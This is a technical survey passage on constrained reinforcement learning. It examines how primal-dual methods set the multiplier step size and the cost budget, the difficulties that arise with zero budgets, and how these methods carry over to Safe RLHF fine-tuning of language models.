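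They also varied β from 0.1 to 5 and removed the λ²/(2β) term entirely. Final cost stayed below 25 throughout, and return stayed between 3,086 and 3,200. Testing robustness would also require values below 0.1, because in the example above lowering β leads to violations, while raising it only pushes cost further below the budget. The mean change in λ grew about ninefold across the sweep. For τ, they report costs within budget at 1, 1.5 and 2, a narrow range for a quantity that scales with reward.

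Their convergence theorem requires β to be small, so that neither the policy nor the multiplier changes too much in response to the other. The theorem is little help in choosing β, however. If rewards can reach 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.99, the range of β they derive shrinks by a factor of more than e^100, and the default of 0.1 is far outside it.

### Learning the step size

Meta-gradient methods keep η but adjust it by gradient descent during training. An ordinary update first changes λ and the networks using the current η. The algorithm then evaluates the result with a second loss, called the outer loss, and differentiates that loss with respect to η. Calian and co-authors applied this method to the multiplier's learning rate in 2021, using the critic's prediction error as the outer loss.

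A simplified version shows the mechanism. The gradient update sets λ′ = λ + ηg, so raising η by a small amount changes λ′ by g times that amount. For one time step with reward r and cost c, the critic's error is

δ = r − λ′c + γQ_next − Q,

where Q and Q_next are its predictions before and after the step. If the predictions stay fixed, the derivative of δ² with respect to η is −2δcg. Gradient descent on η therefore raises η when δcg is positive and lowers it when δcg is negative.

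Suppose the policy exceeds its cost budget and λ has just risen. The critic learned its predictions when the penalty was smaller, so steps that incur cost turn out worse than predicted and δ is negative. The rule then lowers η, which slows the multiplier until the critic has adjusted to the new penalty. This is sensible because the policy would train on outdated predictions if the multiplier changed faster than the critic could learn.

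The drawback is that this outer loss includes neither return nor compliance with the budget as an objective. The critic's task is easiest when the multiplier is constant, even if the policy is over budget. An outer loss that penalised violations would avoid this, but the designer would then have to choose the penalty's weight, which the multiplier was meant to set.

Learning η also requires a step size for η. With plain gradient steps, this step size must be multiplied by 1/σ⁴ when costs are multiplied by σ, so restating costs per step would require a value 10^12 times as large. Learning log η with Adam removes the need for this rescaling, although the starting value of η still depends on the units.

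### Settings removed and added

CSPO is the only one of these rules that keeps all the old settings, because it is designed to make λ0 and η matter less. The table omits settings that a rule shares with PPO-Lagrangian.

| Rule | Settings removed | Settings added | What still depends on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation divided by the budget or budget range | One factor of the cost unit in η; the rest of η if it equals the cap | The cap λ_max and a rule for choosing it | λ_max, from 1 to 30 across five environments |
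| ADRC | K_P, K_I and K_D of the PID update | ω_o, k_ap, k_ad and c_r | The lower bound on ω_o, through L_1 and L_2 |
| CSPO | None | α, ε, two limits on w and its smoothing | α, 0.3 or 0.85 |
| Structural Dual Adaptation | η, and λ0 after the first round | β, τ and λ_max | β, whose exact value depends on λ* |
| Meta-gradients | A fixed η | A starting η, an outer step size and an outer loss | The starting η and, with plain steps, the outer step size |

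## Choosing the cost budget

The cost budget d looks easier to choose than the dual step size η or the initial multiplier λ0, because a designer can state it in time steps. But the same number usually has three roles:

- As a requirement, it is the highest average cost that the people responsible for the robot will accept once it is in use.
- As a training target, it is the cost that training steers the policy towards. A designer may choose a target below the requirement to leave room for error.
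- As a term in the multiplier update, it affects how fast λ can fall.

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that a positive budget confuses the problem specification with an algorithm setting. If cost stands for collisions with people, no positive number is a sensible requirement, so a budget of 25 can only be a tuning choice. They accept positive budgets for costs such as wear or battery use. When they raised the budget from 0 to 15 for a range of existing algorithms, the policies became much less safe on the velocity and Car Circle tasks without earning substantially more reward, though reward rose modestly on harder tasks.

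### Why λ falls slowly under a tight budget

Each gradient update can lower λ by at most ηd, because cost can't fall below zero. With 1,000 time steps per episode, a maximum cost of 1 per step and a budget d of 25, one update can raise λ by as much as 975η but can lower it by no more than 25η.

Suppose λ starts at 0 and the robot has a cost of 60 for 10 updates, then learns to avoid hazards completely. With a budget of 25, the violations add up to 350, and λ takes 14 updates at zero cost to return to 0. With a budget of 5, they add up to 550, and λ takes 110 updates. At 20,000 time steps per update, the smaller budget lengthens the return to 0 from 280,000 time steps to 2.2 million.

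Changing η scales the rise and the fall equally, so it doesn't affect these counts. The same is true of dividing the violation by the budget, as Simsir and colleagues do. With Adam at its usual settings, the counts are 28 and nearly 100.

A real policy would start taking risks again before λ reached 0, and a tight budget usually needs a higher λ. The next table accounts for both, using the frontier F(C) = 10√C and a policy that adapts fully after every update. In the fourth column, λ starts at twice the optimal multiplier λ*.

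| Budget | λ* | Updates to undo 10 updates at cost 60 | Updates from 2λ* to within 10% of λ*, η = 0.002 | Largest stable η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | 14 | 37 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 2.24 | 110 | 420 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 5 | 590 | 4,700 | 5 |

In OmniSafe's 500-update example run, the policy would be too cautious for most of the run at a budget of 5 and for all of it at a budget of 1. Recovering within 37 updates at a budget of 1 would require an η of about 0.25, six times the stability limit at a budget of 25, so no single η suits both budgets. Dividing the violation by the budget helps. With a normalised step size of 0.05, recovery takes 37, 84 and 187 updates at budgets of 25, 5 and 1.

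Some published settings make the imbalance extreme. *Learning When to Act* (2026) trains a controller that chooses how long to wait before its next action. One of its baselines learns the multiplier λ with a budget of 0.01 and a step size of 0.01. If the constraint signal is 1 for an unsafe event and 0 otherwise, one unsafe event raises λ by 0.0099, and it takes 99 safe updates to undo that increase.

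### Training to a tighter budget than the requirement

If training brings the average cost across runs exactly to the budget and the runs scatter evenly around it, half of them end over budget. A designer who can deploy only one run may want to train to a lower target, so that the run is more likely to stay within budget.

The margin depends on how much the final cost varies between runs. In the CarGoal1 results from Ma and colleagues, PPO-Lagrangian's final cost had a standard deviation of 4.5 across five seeds. If final costs are normally distributed around the target, keeping 95 percent of runs within a requirement of 25 takes a margin of 1.645 × 4.5 = 7.4, which puts the target at 17.6.

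However, five seeds give only a rough estimate of the spread. Under the same normal assumption, the 95 percent confidence interval for that standard deviation is about 2.7 to 12.9, so the right margin could be anywhere from 4 to 21, and a margin of 21 would leave almost none of the budget.

The target also has to be low enough to offset any systematic overshoot. In the same study, PPO-Lagrangian's average cost on PointGoal1 was 33.5 ± 2.6, which is 8.5 above the budget. Correcting for both the overshoot and the spread would take a margin of nearly 13, assuming cost moves one for one with the target.

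A small margin reduces the return by about λ* times the margin. On the square-root frontier, lowering the target from 25 to 17.6 reduces the best return from 50 to 42. Where the frontier is flat, as on the Circle task above a cost of 20, a margin barely reduces the return. A lower target also slows the multiplier's fall. At a target of 17.6, λ takes about 24 updates to reverse its rise from 10 updates at a cost of 60, compared with 14 at a target of 25.

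The return lost by tightening the safety budget can also vary widely with a different kind of safety method, a shield that blocks actions that might be unsafe. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) tests a shield on simulated trains. In one setting, cutting the safety budget a hundredfold reduced crashes during training from 124 to 0.3 on average and lowered return from 10.2 to 9.4. In another, budgets across eight orders of magnitude gave the same result, with no crashes. *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain* (2024) warns that a very small threshold can produce policies that fail at the task.

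A margin in the cost budget does not help when some runs fail completely. On the pendulum task in *Learning When to Act*, the final models of the multiplier baseline had an average violation rate of 43 percent, ± 49 percentage points across seeds. A spread that large is possible only if most runs were close to either 0 or 100 percent.

### A limit on the average and a limit on each episode

A margin against differences between runs still controls only average cost, and an acceptable average can include episodes with much higher costs. Wagner and colleagues trained a PPO-Lagrangian policy on Car Circle with a cost limit of zero. Its mean cost was 22, which would satisfy an average limit of 25, but 86 percent of episodes had no cost, so the other 14 percent must have averaged about 157.

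Lowering the mean cost far enough limits how many individual episodes have a cost above 25. Because cost can't be negative, the share of such episodes is at most the mean cost divided by 25. Guaranteeing a share of at most 5 percent without knowing anything else about the distribution therefore requires a mean of 1.25 or less. On the square-root frontier, that reduces the best return from 50 to 11. If episode costs are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 6, a mean of 15.1 is low enough, and the best return is 39.

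A limit on each policy lies between these two. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds up max(0, expected cost − budget) over all the policies used during learning. A policy under budget can't offset one over budget, but each policy's cost is still an average over possible episodes. Keeping this sum at zero from the start requires a known policy strictly within the budget, because the learner initially knows nothing about the task. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) also assumes that such a policy is known.

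For a limit on each episode, the policy needs the remaining budget as an input. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, give the example of a robot with two safe routes through a hazard. The routes cross, and switching routes at the crossing breaks the limit. The right choice there depends on the cost so far, which ordinary sensor readings don't include. Sootla and colleagues therefore add the remaining budget to the policy's inputs. It starts at d and falls with every unit of cost.

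This input also helped with average limits. On a pendulum task with three seeds, PPO-Lagrangian had trouble converging without it and almost never exceeded its average limit with it. Both versions used default settings, so tuning might have narrowed the gap.

In *Safety Modulation*, Zhang and Guo (2025) replace the multiplier with a weight on reward that depends on the cost so far plus the predicted future cost. In their example with a budget of 25, the weight is 0.89 at an expected total of 23, 0.67 at 24, zero at 25 and −2 at 26. Above the budget the weight is negative, so it penalizes only positive rewards and turns a negative reward, such as the one for driving away from a goal, into a bonus.

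### Moving the budget during training

The cost budget can change during training. Sootla and colleagues start with a strict budget and loosen it, because they observed smaller bursts of cost early in training when the budget was low. On Safety Gym tasks, they raised it from 10 to 25 in steps of 5. Over five runs, this schedule gave similar returns to the same PID method with a fixed budget, and generally lower costs during training. They acknowledge that the schedule needs more data, since the algorithm in effect learns a series of policies.

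They also tested an automatic version on tasks where every episode has to stay within the limit. A controller compares the measured cost with a planned sequence of budgets. It raises the working budget when the cost is well below the plan and lowers it when the cost is above it.

Ma and colleagues move the budget in the opposite direction, from loose to strict. They allow violations during training and want to keep the policy from getting stuck at low reward. Their method, Adversarial Constrained Policy Optimization (ACPO), alternates between two stages:

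1. Maximise return while keeping cost within the current budget. The return reached becomes the return floor.
2. Minimise cost while keeping return above that floor. The cost reached becomes the new budget.

For example, suppose the frontier is a return of 10√C at cost C, and training has reached a return of 50 at a cost of 60. That policy is far from the frontier, because a return of 50 is possible at a cost of 25. The second stage can lower cost towards 25 without reducing return, and the first can then search for a higher return at the lower cost. Once the policy is on the frontier, neither stage can improve it, even if its cost is still far from the required budget.

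A third stage moves the budget by a fixed fraction of the remaining gap. With a fraction of one half, a budget of 65 becomes 45, then 35, then 30 on the way to 25. If the policy's cost is over the required budget, this stage also replaces the policy with the most similar one that meets the new budget.

ACPO uses interior-point policy optimization (IPO) instead of a multiplier. IPO adds a penalty that grows steeply as cost approaches the budget. The fairest comparison is therefore with IPO at a fixed budget. The table gives return, with mean cost in brackets, for a budget of 25 and five seeds.

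| Task | ACPO | IPO, fixed budget | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 26.5 ± 2.7 (26.9) | 25.5 ± 0.5 (27.5) | 20.7 ± 5.1 (21.0) |
| CarCircle1 | 14.0 ± 0.2 (24.3) | 13.9 ± 0.1 (26.8) | 13.1 ± 2.7 (151.6) |
| PointGoal1 | 22.4 ± 1.3 (26.7) | 20.8 ± 2.6 (27.9) | 23.3 ± 0.5 (33.5) |
| PointCircle1 | 27.1 ± 1.1 (1.1) | 31.5 ± 4.6 (6.2) | 24.8 ± 10.7 (92.0) |

Changing the budget had little clear effect on these tasks. ACPO's gains over IPO on the first three are no larger than the spread between seeds, and its mean cost is slightly over budget on both Goal tasks. On PointCircle1, its cost was less than 5 percent of the budget and it received less reward than IPO. Ma and colleagues suggest that this task is too simple to benefit from extra exploration.

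The results on a simulated four-legged robot are stronger. ACPO scored 0.93 ± 0.02, while IPO scored about 0.85 both with and without a preset schedule that tightened the budget. All three versions met the constraints. Because the schedule made little difference to IPO's score, ACPO's gain probably comes from holding return steady while cost falls, not from the loose start alone. ACPO does require the designer to choose a starting budget, the fraction for the third stage and the length of the first two stages.

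These experiments don't show how a moving budget would work with a learned multiplier. Because λ takes time to adjust, the policy would be more cautious than necessary after the budget rises and over budget for a while after it falls. A loose-to-strict schedule therefore needs time at the final budget before training ends.

### When the algorithm chooses the threshold

*Meta SAC-Lag* (Honari, Soufi Enayati and colleagues, 2024) goes further by letting the algorithm choose the threshold. The method extends SAC-Lagrangian with meta-gradients, the technique Calian and co-authors used to learn η. Each episode ends at the first failure, and the cost critic predicts the discounted probability of failure. The threshold starts at 1, which no predicted probability should exceed, so at first the constraint has no effect and λ can only fall.

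At each step, the algorithm uses the current threshold to update λ first and the policy second. It then computes λ × predicted cost − predicted return for the updated policy, and moves the threshold in the direction that increases this quantity. Honari and colleagues explain that the threshold should reflect the policy's worst-case performance.

A higher threshold lowers λ, which pushes the policy towards higher cost. Suppose one more unit of predicted cost brings 3 more units of predicted return. At λ = 2, the extra unit changes the quantity by 2 − 3 = −1, so the threshold falls. At λ = 4, the change is +1, so the threshold rises. At λ = 3, the threshold does not change. This value of λ is the slope of the frontier at that point, and every point on a smooth frontier has a matching λ. The threshold can therefore stop anywhere along the frontier, depending on the starting values and step sizes.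 The objective does not specify how many failures are acceptable.

The method still requires some tuning, because its initial multipliers (10 to 1,000, depending on the task) come from values that Honari and colleagues tuned for the fixed-threshold version.

Across five simulated tasks, Meta SAC-Lag had higher return and fewer failures than the fixed-threshold version on two, and lower return and more failures on one. On the other two, it did better on one measure and worse on the other. On CarCircle2, for instance, its return was 13.8 with a failure rate of 0.31, compared with 11.7 and 0.10 for the fixed threshold. Someone who can accept failures in at most 10 percent of episodes needs the fixed threshold, despite its lower return. Honari and colleagues also used Meta SAC-Lag to train a real robot arm to pour coffee, which shows that the method can run on hardware but not what failure rate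 would be acceptable there.

The learned threshold can't easily serve as a requirement, because the critic's prediction gives a failure five steps ahead only 8 percent of the weight of an immediate one. A threshold of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that the policy fails in half of all episodes. Someone still has to state an acceptable failure rate and test the final policy against it. In the methods from Sootla and colleagues and from Ma and colleagues, the designer fixes the final budget, and the algorithm changes only the intermediate targets used during training.

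The operator can also set the budget after training. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Real-Time Budget Constraints* (2023) plans the agent's behaviour to fit whatever budget it receives at run time, which avoids training a separate policy for each budget. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* also accepts a new budget for each deployment, but it restarts the multiplier λ at zero, so the first episodes can be over budget. λ also falls more slowly when the budget is tight. In PointGoal, where budgets range from 10 to 50, λ needs at least five episodes to fall from its cap to zero at a budget of 10, but can do so in one episode at a budget of 50.

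## When the budget is zero

A designer who wants no collisions can set the budget d to 0 in the same training loop. Cost can't be negative, so with d = 0 the violation g can't be negative either. Unlike with a small positive budget, the gradient update can then only raise the multiplier or leave it unchanged, never lower it.

### A multiplier that only rises

So and Fan (2023), in *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explain how a zero budget affects training for robots that must stay out of danger at every moment. λ rises as long as the policy has any cost, and it never falls. As λ rises, the cost term in the policy gradient grows or, if the algorithm divides the objective by 1 + λ, the weight on reward shrinks. In both cases, reward permanently loses weight relative to cost.

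Other update rules also have trouble with a zero budget. Adam averages past violations, none of which are negative, so it never lowers λ either. In a PID update, the proportional term falls when cost falls, but the running sum of violations doesn't. The rule from Simsir and colleagues is undefined because it divides the violation by the budget.

Suppose each episode offers one choice, between the shortcut from the first section, which adds 0.9 reward and 10 time steps of contact, and a detour that adds neither reward nor cost. If the policy takes the shortcut with probability q, the Lagrangian is q(0.9 − 10λ) + λd. The best policy always takes the shortcut when λ is below 0.09 and never takes it when λ is above 0.09. The dual value, the highest Lagrangian any policy can reach at a given λ, is therefore max(0, 0.9 − 10λ) + λd. The optimal multiplier λ* minimises the dual value.

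| λ | Dual value at a budget of 1 | Dual value at a budget of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 |

At a budget of 1, only λ = 0.09 is optimal. At a budget of 0, every λ from 0.09 upwards is optimal, so nothing brings λ back down after it overshoots.

The rise would stop if the policy's cost reached exactly zero, but that rarely happens while the policy is exploring. A network that chooses between a few actions normally gives each at least a tiny probability. For continuous actions such as motor forces, the policy usually adds random variation. In *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) kept the standard deviation of this variation above about 0.14 in the policies they trained to collect data, to keep the robots exploring.

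Suppose the robot in the example still takes the shortcut in 1 percent of episodes, which gives a mean cost of 0.1. With the plain rule at η = 0.002, λ gains about 0.1 over 500 rounds, slightly more than the 0.09 needed to discourage the shortcut. With Adam, the step size hardly depends on the size of a steady violation, so at η = 0.035 a constant violation of 0.1 adds 17.5 to λ over 500 rounds, nearly 200 times the amount needed.

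Sampling noise also moves λ only upward. With 20 episodes per round, about four rounds in five contain no shortcut and leave λ unchanged, and the rest raise it. With a positive budget, the rounds without a shortcut would lower λ.

### No policy with room to spare

Many guarantees for primal-dual training, including the zero-duality-gap proof by Paternain and colleagues, assume that some policy has a cost J_C strictly below the budget d. Such a policy is called a Slater point, and its slack is ζ = d − J_C. When d = 0, there is no Slater point, because no policy has a cost below zero.

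Slack limits how large λ* can be. At λ*, the highest value of the Lagrangian equals F(d), the best return within the budget. If a Slater point has return J_S, its Lagrangian can't be higher than that, so J_S + λ*ζ ≤ F(d). This gives

λ* ≤ (F(d) − J_S)/ζ.

On PointGoal1, unconstrained PPO earned a return of 26.3, while a robot that stands still in a safe place earns a return of 0 and incurs no safety cost. If 26.3 is the highest possible return, λ* is at most 26.3 divided by the budget, which is 1.05 for a budget of 25 and 105 for a budget of 0.25. At a budget of 0, the formula gives no upper limit because it would require dividing by zero.

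*Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) has a bound that is also inversely proportional to the slack, and its algorithm needs a constant calculated from this bound before it can run. To prevent violations despite estimation errors, the algorithm trains with slightly tighter constraints than the real ones, and choosing how much to tighten them requires knowing the slack. With a budget of zero, any tighter constraint would be impossible to meet.

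A finite λ* can still exist without a Slater point. If a task has finitely many states and actions, the constrained problem is a linear programme. If some policy also has zero cost, the programme has an optimal solution and therefore a finite optimal multiplier, even without slack. The frontier then starts with a straight segment of finite slope, and λ* can be that slope or any larger number, as in the shortcut example.

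With continuous actions, there may be no finite λ*. The square-root frontier 10√C becomes infinitely steep as cost approaches zero, so the policy's cost at a fixed λ, 25/λ², is positive for every finite λ. The next table shows a run with a budget of 0, η = 0.002, λ0 = 1 and a policy that adapts fully after every update.

| Rounds | λ | Cost | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4.2 | 1.4 | 11.8 |
| 5,000 | 9.1 | 0.30 | 5.5 |
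| 50,000 | 19.6 | 0.07 | 2.6 |

Cost approaches zero but never reaches it, and return roughly halves with each tenfold increase in training length. λ keeps rising indefinitely here because every finite value leaves some cost, not because the update rule is faulty.

### Experiments with teams of robots

In *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL*, Zhang, So and colleagues (2025) tested a multi-agent version of PPO-Lagrangian with a violation threshold of zero, using eight simulated tasks and three seeds. (They are not the Zhang and colleagues of earlier sections.) The official code for this baseline sets η to 0.0000001, so λ stays close to its starting value throughout training.

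The teams generally did well at the task but often violated the constraint with λ0 = 1, while with λ0 = 5 they were much safer but did the task poorly. In one task, three agents have to pass through a corridor and cover three goals. The team left one agent behind at λ0 = 1 and ignored the goals altogether at λ0 = 5.

Zhang and colleagues also raised η to 0.003, the smallest value at which the constraint affected training. The learning curves became less smooth than those of their own method, and this version performed worst of all the methods on the six tasks with simple simulated particles. A multiplier that only rises could explain this result. Runs at a positive threshold would be needed to show how much of the instability comes from the zero threshold.

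### AutoCost: zero and negative limits

*AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023) tested the effect of the budget most directly. It compared PPO-Lagrangian with constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which searches at each update for the best small policy change whose predicted cost stays within the limit, and has no slowly learned multiplier. On Safety Gym, both algorithms reduced average cost to about 0.5 when the limit was 0.5. With a limit of 0, neither reached zero violations, even after training had converged.

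He and colleagues then tried negative limits, which no policy can meet. CPO came close to zero violations at a limit of −0.1 and reached zero at −1.0, but with a large loss of return. They attribute this to CPO ignoring reward and trying only to reduce cost when the limit is impossible to meet. The limit of −0.1 probably had a weaker effect because CPO predicts cost with a linear approximation, which can fall slightly below zero even though real cost can't. Some updates could then still aim to increase reward.

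PPO-Lagrangian behaved much the same at negative limits as at zero. He et al. say that a negative limit applies roughly the same penalty at each policy update. This isn't obvious under the plain gradient update, where a limit of −1 adds η more to λ in every round than a limit of zero would. This extra η would matter less if Adam updates λ, or if λ is already large and the algorithm divides the objective by 1 + λ.

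The published curves show return and cost but not λ, so they can't confirm either explanation.

Since changing the limit hadn't helped PPO-Lagrangian, He and colleagues changed the cost signal, first by assigning a cost to every step that brought the robot closer to the nearest hazard. PPO-Lagrangian then came close to zero violations with a satisfactory return. CPO reached zero quickly, but its return dropped.

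AutoCost automates the search for such a signal. It adds an "intrinsic" cost to the original one, calculated from the robot's hazard sensors by a neural network with only 41 parameters. The search works as follows:

1. Create 50 networks with random parameters.
2. Train both CPO and PPO-Lagrangian with each network's intrinsic cost.
3. Keep the 10 percent of networks with the fewest real violations. If more than 10 percent reach zero, keep those with the highest return.
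4. Produce the next 50 networks by randomly changing the parameters of the ones kept, and repeat.

The search took 54 hours on one task, in which the Point robot must reach goals among hazards. He et al. then used the winning network unchanged on other tasks, with five seeds. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO both reached zero violations on the Goal and Push tasks, with hazards and with fixed pillars, and also with the Car robot. On the four-legged Doggo, PPO-Lagrangian reached zero violations, but CPO earned no meaningful reward with or without the intrinsic cost. Return was usually lower with the intrinsic cost than without it.

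The network assigns high cost to positions just outside a hazard, so it acts as a safety margin. A hand-made margin three times the original size also produced zero violations, but with a much lower return. The network also succeeded on tasks that were not used in the search, which is good evidence that the learned margin transfers within Safety Gym, where the sensors and obstacles are similar. A robot with different sensors would need a new search.

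However, the result doesn't show that primal-dual training can satisfy a zero budget. The network's output passes through a sigmoid function, which is always above zero, so the combined cost is positive even when the robot is far from any hazard. No policy can therefore meet the limit used in training, and the combined cost stayed above zero throughout. The real violations disappeared because the algorithms kept penalizing a stricter cost that could never meet its limit.

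### Ways out and what they assume

A small positive budget restores the Slater point, provided that some policy has zero cost. If each violation costs at least 1, a budget of d limits the share of episodes with any violation to d, so a budget of 0.01 allows at most 1 episode in 100. But λ then falls by at most 0.01η per update, so it can still barely decrease. A small budget suits cases where a low rate of violations is acceptable and training is long enough for λ to come down.

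Loosening a tight limit doesn't always make an algorithm converge. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares a shield with CPO and PPO-Lagrangian. Both baselines seemed to struggle at small limits, so the study raised the limit to 0.5. In four of the six environments, neither converged within a million time steps. In the two simplest, CPO converged but PPO-Lagrangian didn't, probably because its multiplier converged slowly. That explanation is a guess, because the study used only three runs each and didn't test other multiplier settings.

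A cap on λ stops it from growing indefinitely, but with a budget of zero, λ is likely to end up at the cap. From then on, the method is the same as training with a large fixed penalty. In the shortcut example, any cap above 0.09 gives the right policy, but on the square-root frontier, a cap of 10 still leaves a cost of 0.25. Both remedies therefore work only if a finite λ* exists and the designer can choose a value above it without letting the penalty overwhelm the reward.

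The usual argument against fixed penalties is weaker when the budget is zero. *Position* trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70 percent. No fixed penalty in the sweep hit 70 percent, while a learned multiplier did over a broad range of step sizes. But unlike that target, which lies between the extremes, zero is the lowest possible cost, so every sufficiently large penalty gives the same answer if λ* is finite. In practice, the penalty size needed still varies. Zhang and colleagues tried penalties of 0.02, 0.1 and 0.5 on their multi-agent tasks, and none worked well on all of them.

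Ending the episode at the first violation replaces the penalty with the loss of all later reward. This deters violations only if the later reward is worth more than what the violation gains. Unconstrained PPO earns about 0.026 per time step on PointGoal1, so in the last 34 steps of an episode, a shortcut worth 0.9 exceeds everything the robot could still earn. With a discount factor of 0.99, all future reward is worth only about 2.6, so a violation that gains more than that increases the return at any point in the episode. If the robot loses reward at every step, ending the episode early is even a benefit. Early in training, short episodes also give the robot little experience of the task beyond the first hazard.

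*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) lets the episode continue but replaces the reward with a fixed penalty n at every step after the budget is spent. With a budget of zero, the penalty starts after the first violation. This method works even when ordinary rewards are negative, as long as the penalty is worse. The theory matches the strict constraint only as n grows without limit, so the designer again has to choose an n that is large enough but doesn't disrupt training.

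A feasibility formulation considers whether a policy can avoid danger from a given state, rather than how much cost it incurs. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduces one such method, RESPO. It maximizes reward while keeping the robot safe in states where the robot can stay safe forever, and follows the safest available policy in all other states. In random environments, RESPO weights these two goals by the estimated probability that even the safest policy will reach a state from which it can't stay safe. The method therefore depends on how well a network can learn that probability, which is hard to check for rare events.

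Simsir and colleagues ran RESPO with a budget of zero alongside methods with a budget of 25. A lower return for RESPO would not necessarily mean it is a worse algorithm, since it had to meet a stricter limit.

Another approach uses a signed safety measure h, which is positive in danger and negative outside it. A policy can then satisfy the constraint with room to spare even though no contact is allowed. Summing signed values over an episode doesn't work, though. He et al. tried a cost equal to the decrease in distance to the nearest hazard, which is negative when the robot moves away. These changes add up to the starting distance minus the final distance, whatever happens in between. Neither algorithm reached zero violations with this cost.

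So and Fan avoid this cancellation by using the highest h in the episode instead of the sum. Their method, the epigraph form, also removes the multiplier. It trains the policy to minimise whichever is larger, the highest h or the amount by which return falls short of a target. The policy takes the target as an input. When the robot is in use, the method picks the highest target that still appears safe. A very high or low target doesn't enlarge the policy gradient, because the method subtracts the target instead of multiplying by it.

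In the multi-agent version from Zhang and colleagues, between 97.9 and 99.0 percent of agents stayed safe for the whole episode on the six particle tasks, with the same settings throughout. The remaining violations come at least partly from errors in the network that predicts h. On one task, requiring the predicted h to be below −0.5 instead of 0 raised the safe share from 93.4 to 100 percent but made task performance somewhat worse. The epigraph form therefore replaces λ with a safety margin that the designer still has to set.

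*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the multiplier but learns a separate value for each state and adds a quadratic penalty. The penalty responds to violations immediately, which should reduce oscillation. However, its gradient shrinks in proportion to the violation, so when violations are close to zero, the multipliers still have to provide most of the correction.

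### Measuring results at zero

Benchmarks often report cost divided by the budget, so that any score up to 1 counts as safe. At a budget of zero this ratio is undefined. Liu and colleagues therefore define normalised cost as

(C + ε)/(d + ε),

where C is the measured cost and ε is a small positive number. With d = 0, the score is 1 + C/ε. A policy with a cost of 0.5 scores 1.5 if ε is 1, 6 if ε is 0.1, and 51 if ε is 0.01. Only a cost of exactly zero gives a score of 1, so ε doesn't affect whether a single result counts as safe.

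The choice of ε can affect averages, however, and the benchmark averages each algorithm's score over three budgets. Suppose an algorithm has a cost of 0.5 at a budget of 0, 5 at a budget of 10, and 10 at a budget of 20. Its average score is 0.86 with ε = 1, which counts as safe, but 2.3 with ε = 0.1, which doesn't. Liu and colleagues' experiments use budgets between 10 and 80, where a small ε hardly matters. Anyone who adds a zero budget to such a benchmark should report the results for that budget separately, as raw cost or as the share of episodes with any violation.

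Readers also need the number of test episodes to interpret a measured cost of zero. Zhang and colleagues flew small drones through a corridor from 16 starting positions, and every flight succeeded. If the flights are independent trials, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is still 17 percent. At the same confidence level, it takes about 300 episodes without a violation to show that fewer than 1 percent of episodes contain one, and about 3,000 to show that fewer than 0.1 percent do.

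## Multiplier settings in language-model training

Developers also use the primal-dual loop to fine-tune language models, often with a budget of zero. The multiplier λ can fall even with a zero budget, because the cost is a score from a trained model and can be negative.

The policy is the language model, an action is the next token (a word or part of one), and an episode is one response to a prompt. In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the language model trains on the reward model's scores. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked crowdworkers to judge helpfulness and harm separately. A reward model R scores helpfulness, a cost model C scores harm, and PPO-Lagrangian trains the language model on R − λC.

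### A budget on a learned score

A harm score has no natural units, unlike a count of time steps spent in a hazard. A reward model learns only from differences between scores. It predicts that people prefer response A to response B with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(R_A − R_B))), so adding 10 to every score leaves its predictions unchanged. If the cost model were trained the same way, its zero would be arbitrary, and so would any budget on its output.

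Dai and colleagues used extra labels to set the zero point of the cost model's scores. Crowdworkers checked each response against 14 categories of harm and marked it as safe or harmful. An extra term in the cost model's training then pushed the scores of harmful responses above zero and those of safe responses below. If the cost model is well calibrated, a score of −3 means a 95 percent chance that the response is safe.

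The spread of a cost model's scores depends on how the model was trained. Dai and colleagues trained new reward and cost models in each of their three rounds, and penalised large scores only in the last two. A budget of −3 can therefore be stricter with one cost model than with another.

The budget also limits only the mean score. Dai and colleagues first wrote the constraint for every single response, then replaced it with a limit on the average because that version was too hard to guarantee. If harmful responses score +5 and safe ones −5, a mean of 0 allows half of all responses to be harmful, and a mean of −3 allows 20 percent. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) states that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee on how likely the trained model is to meet even this average limit, and uses a statistical framework to provide one.

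### The pull of the starting model

RLHF has a second penalty that the robot tasks lack. It subtracts β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's response probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. For a fixed λ, the best policy then gives each response a probability proportional to

starting probability × exp((R − λC)/β).

Each λ has a single best policy, so the mean cost changes smoothly with λ even where the return–cost frontier is straight. The rate of change depends on β.

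Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give a harmful answer to a risky prompt or to refuse. The harmful answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of +5, and the refusal has a reward of 0 and a cost of −5. The budget is −3.

| KL weight β | λ* | Mean cost if λ is 10% too low | Mean cost at λ* | Mean cost if λ is 10% too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.314 | 3.5 | −3 | −4.9 |
| 1 | 0.439 | −2.2 | −3 | −3.6 |

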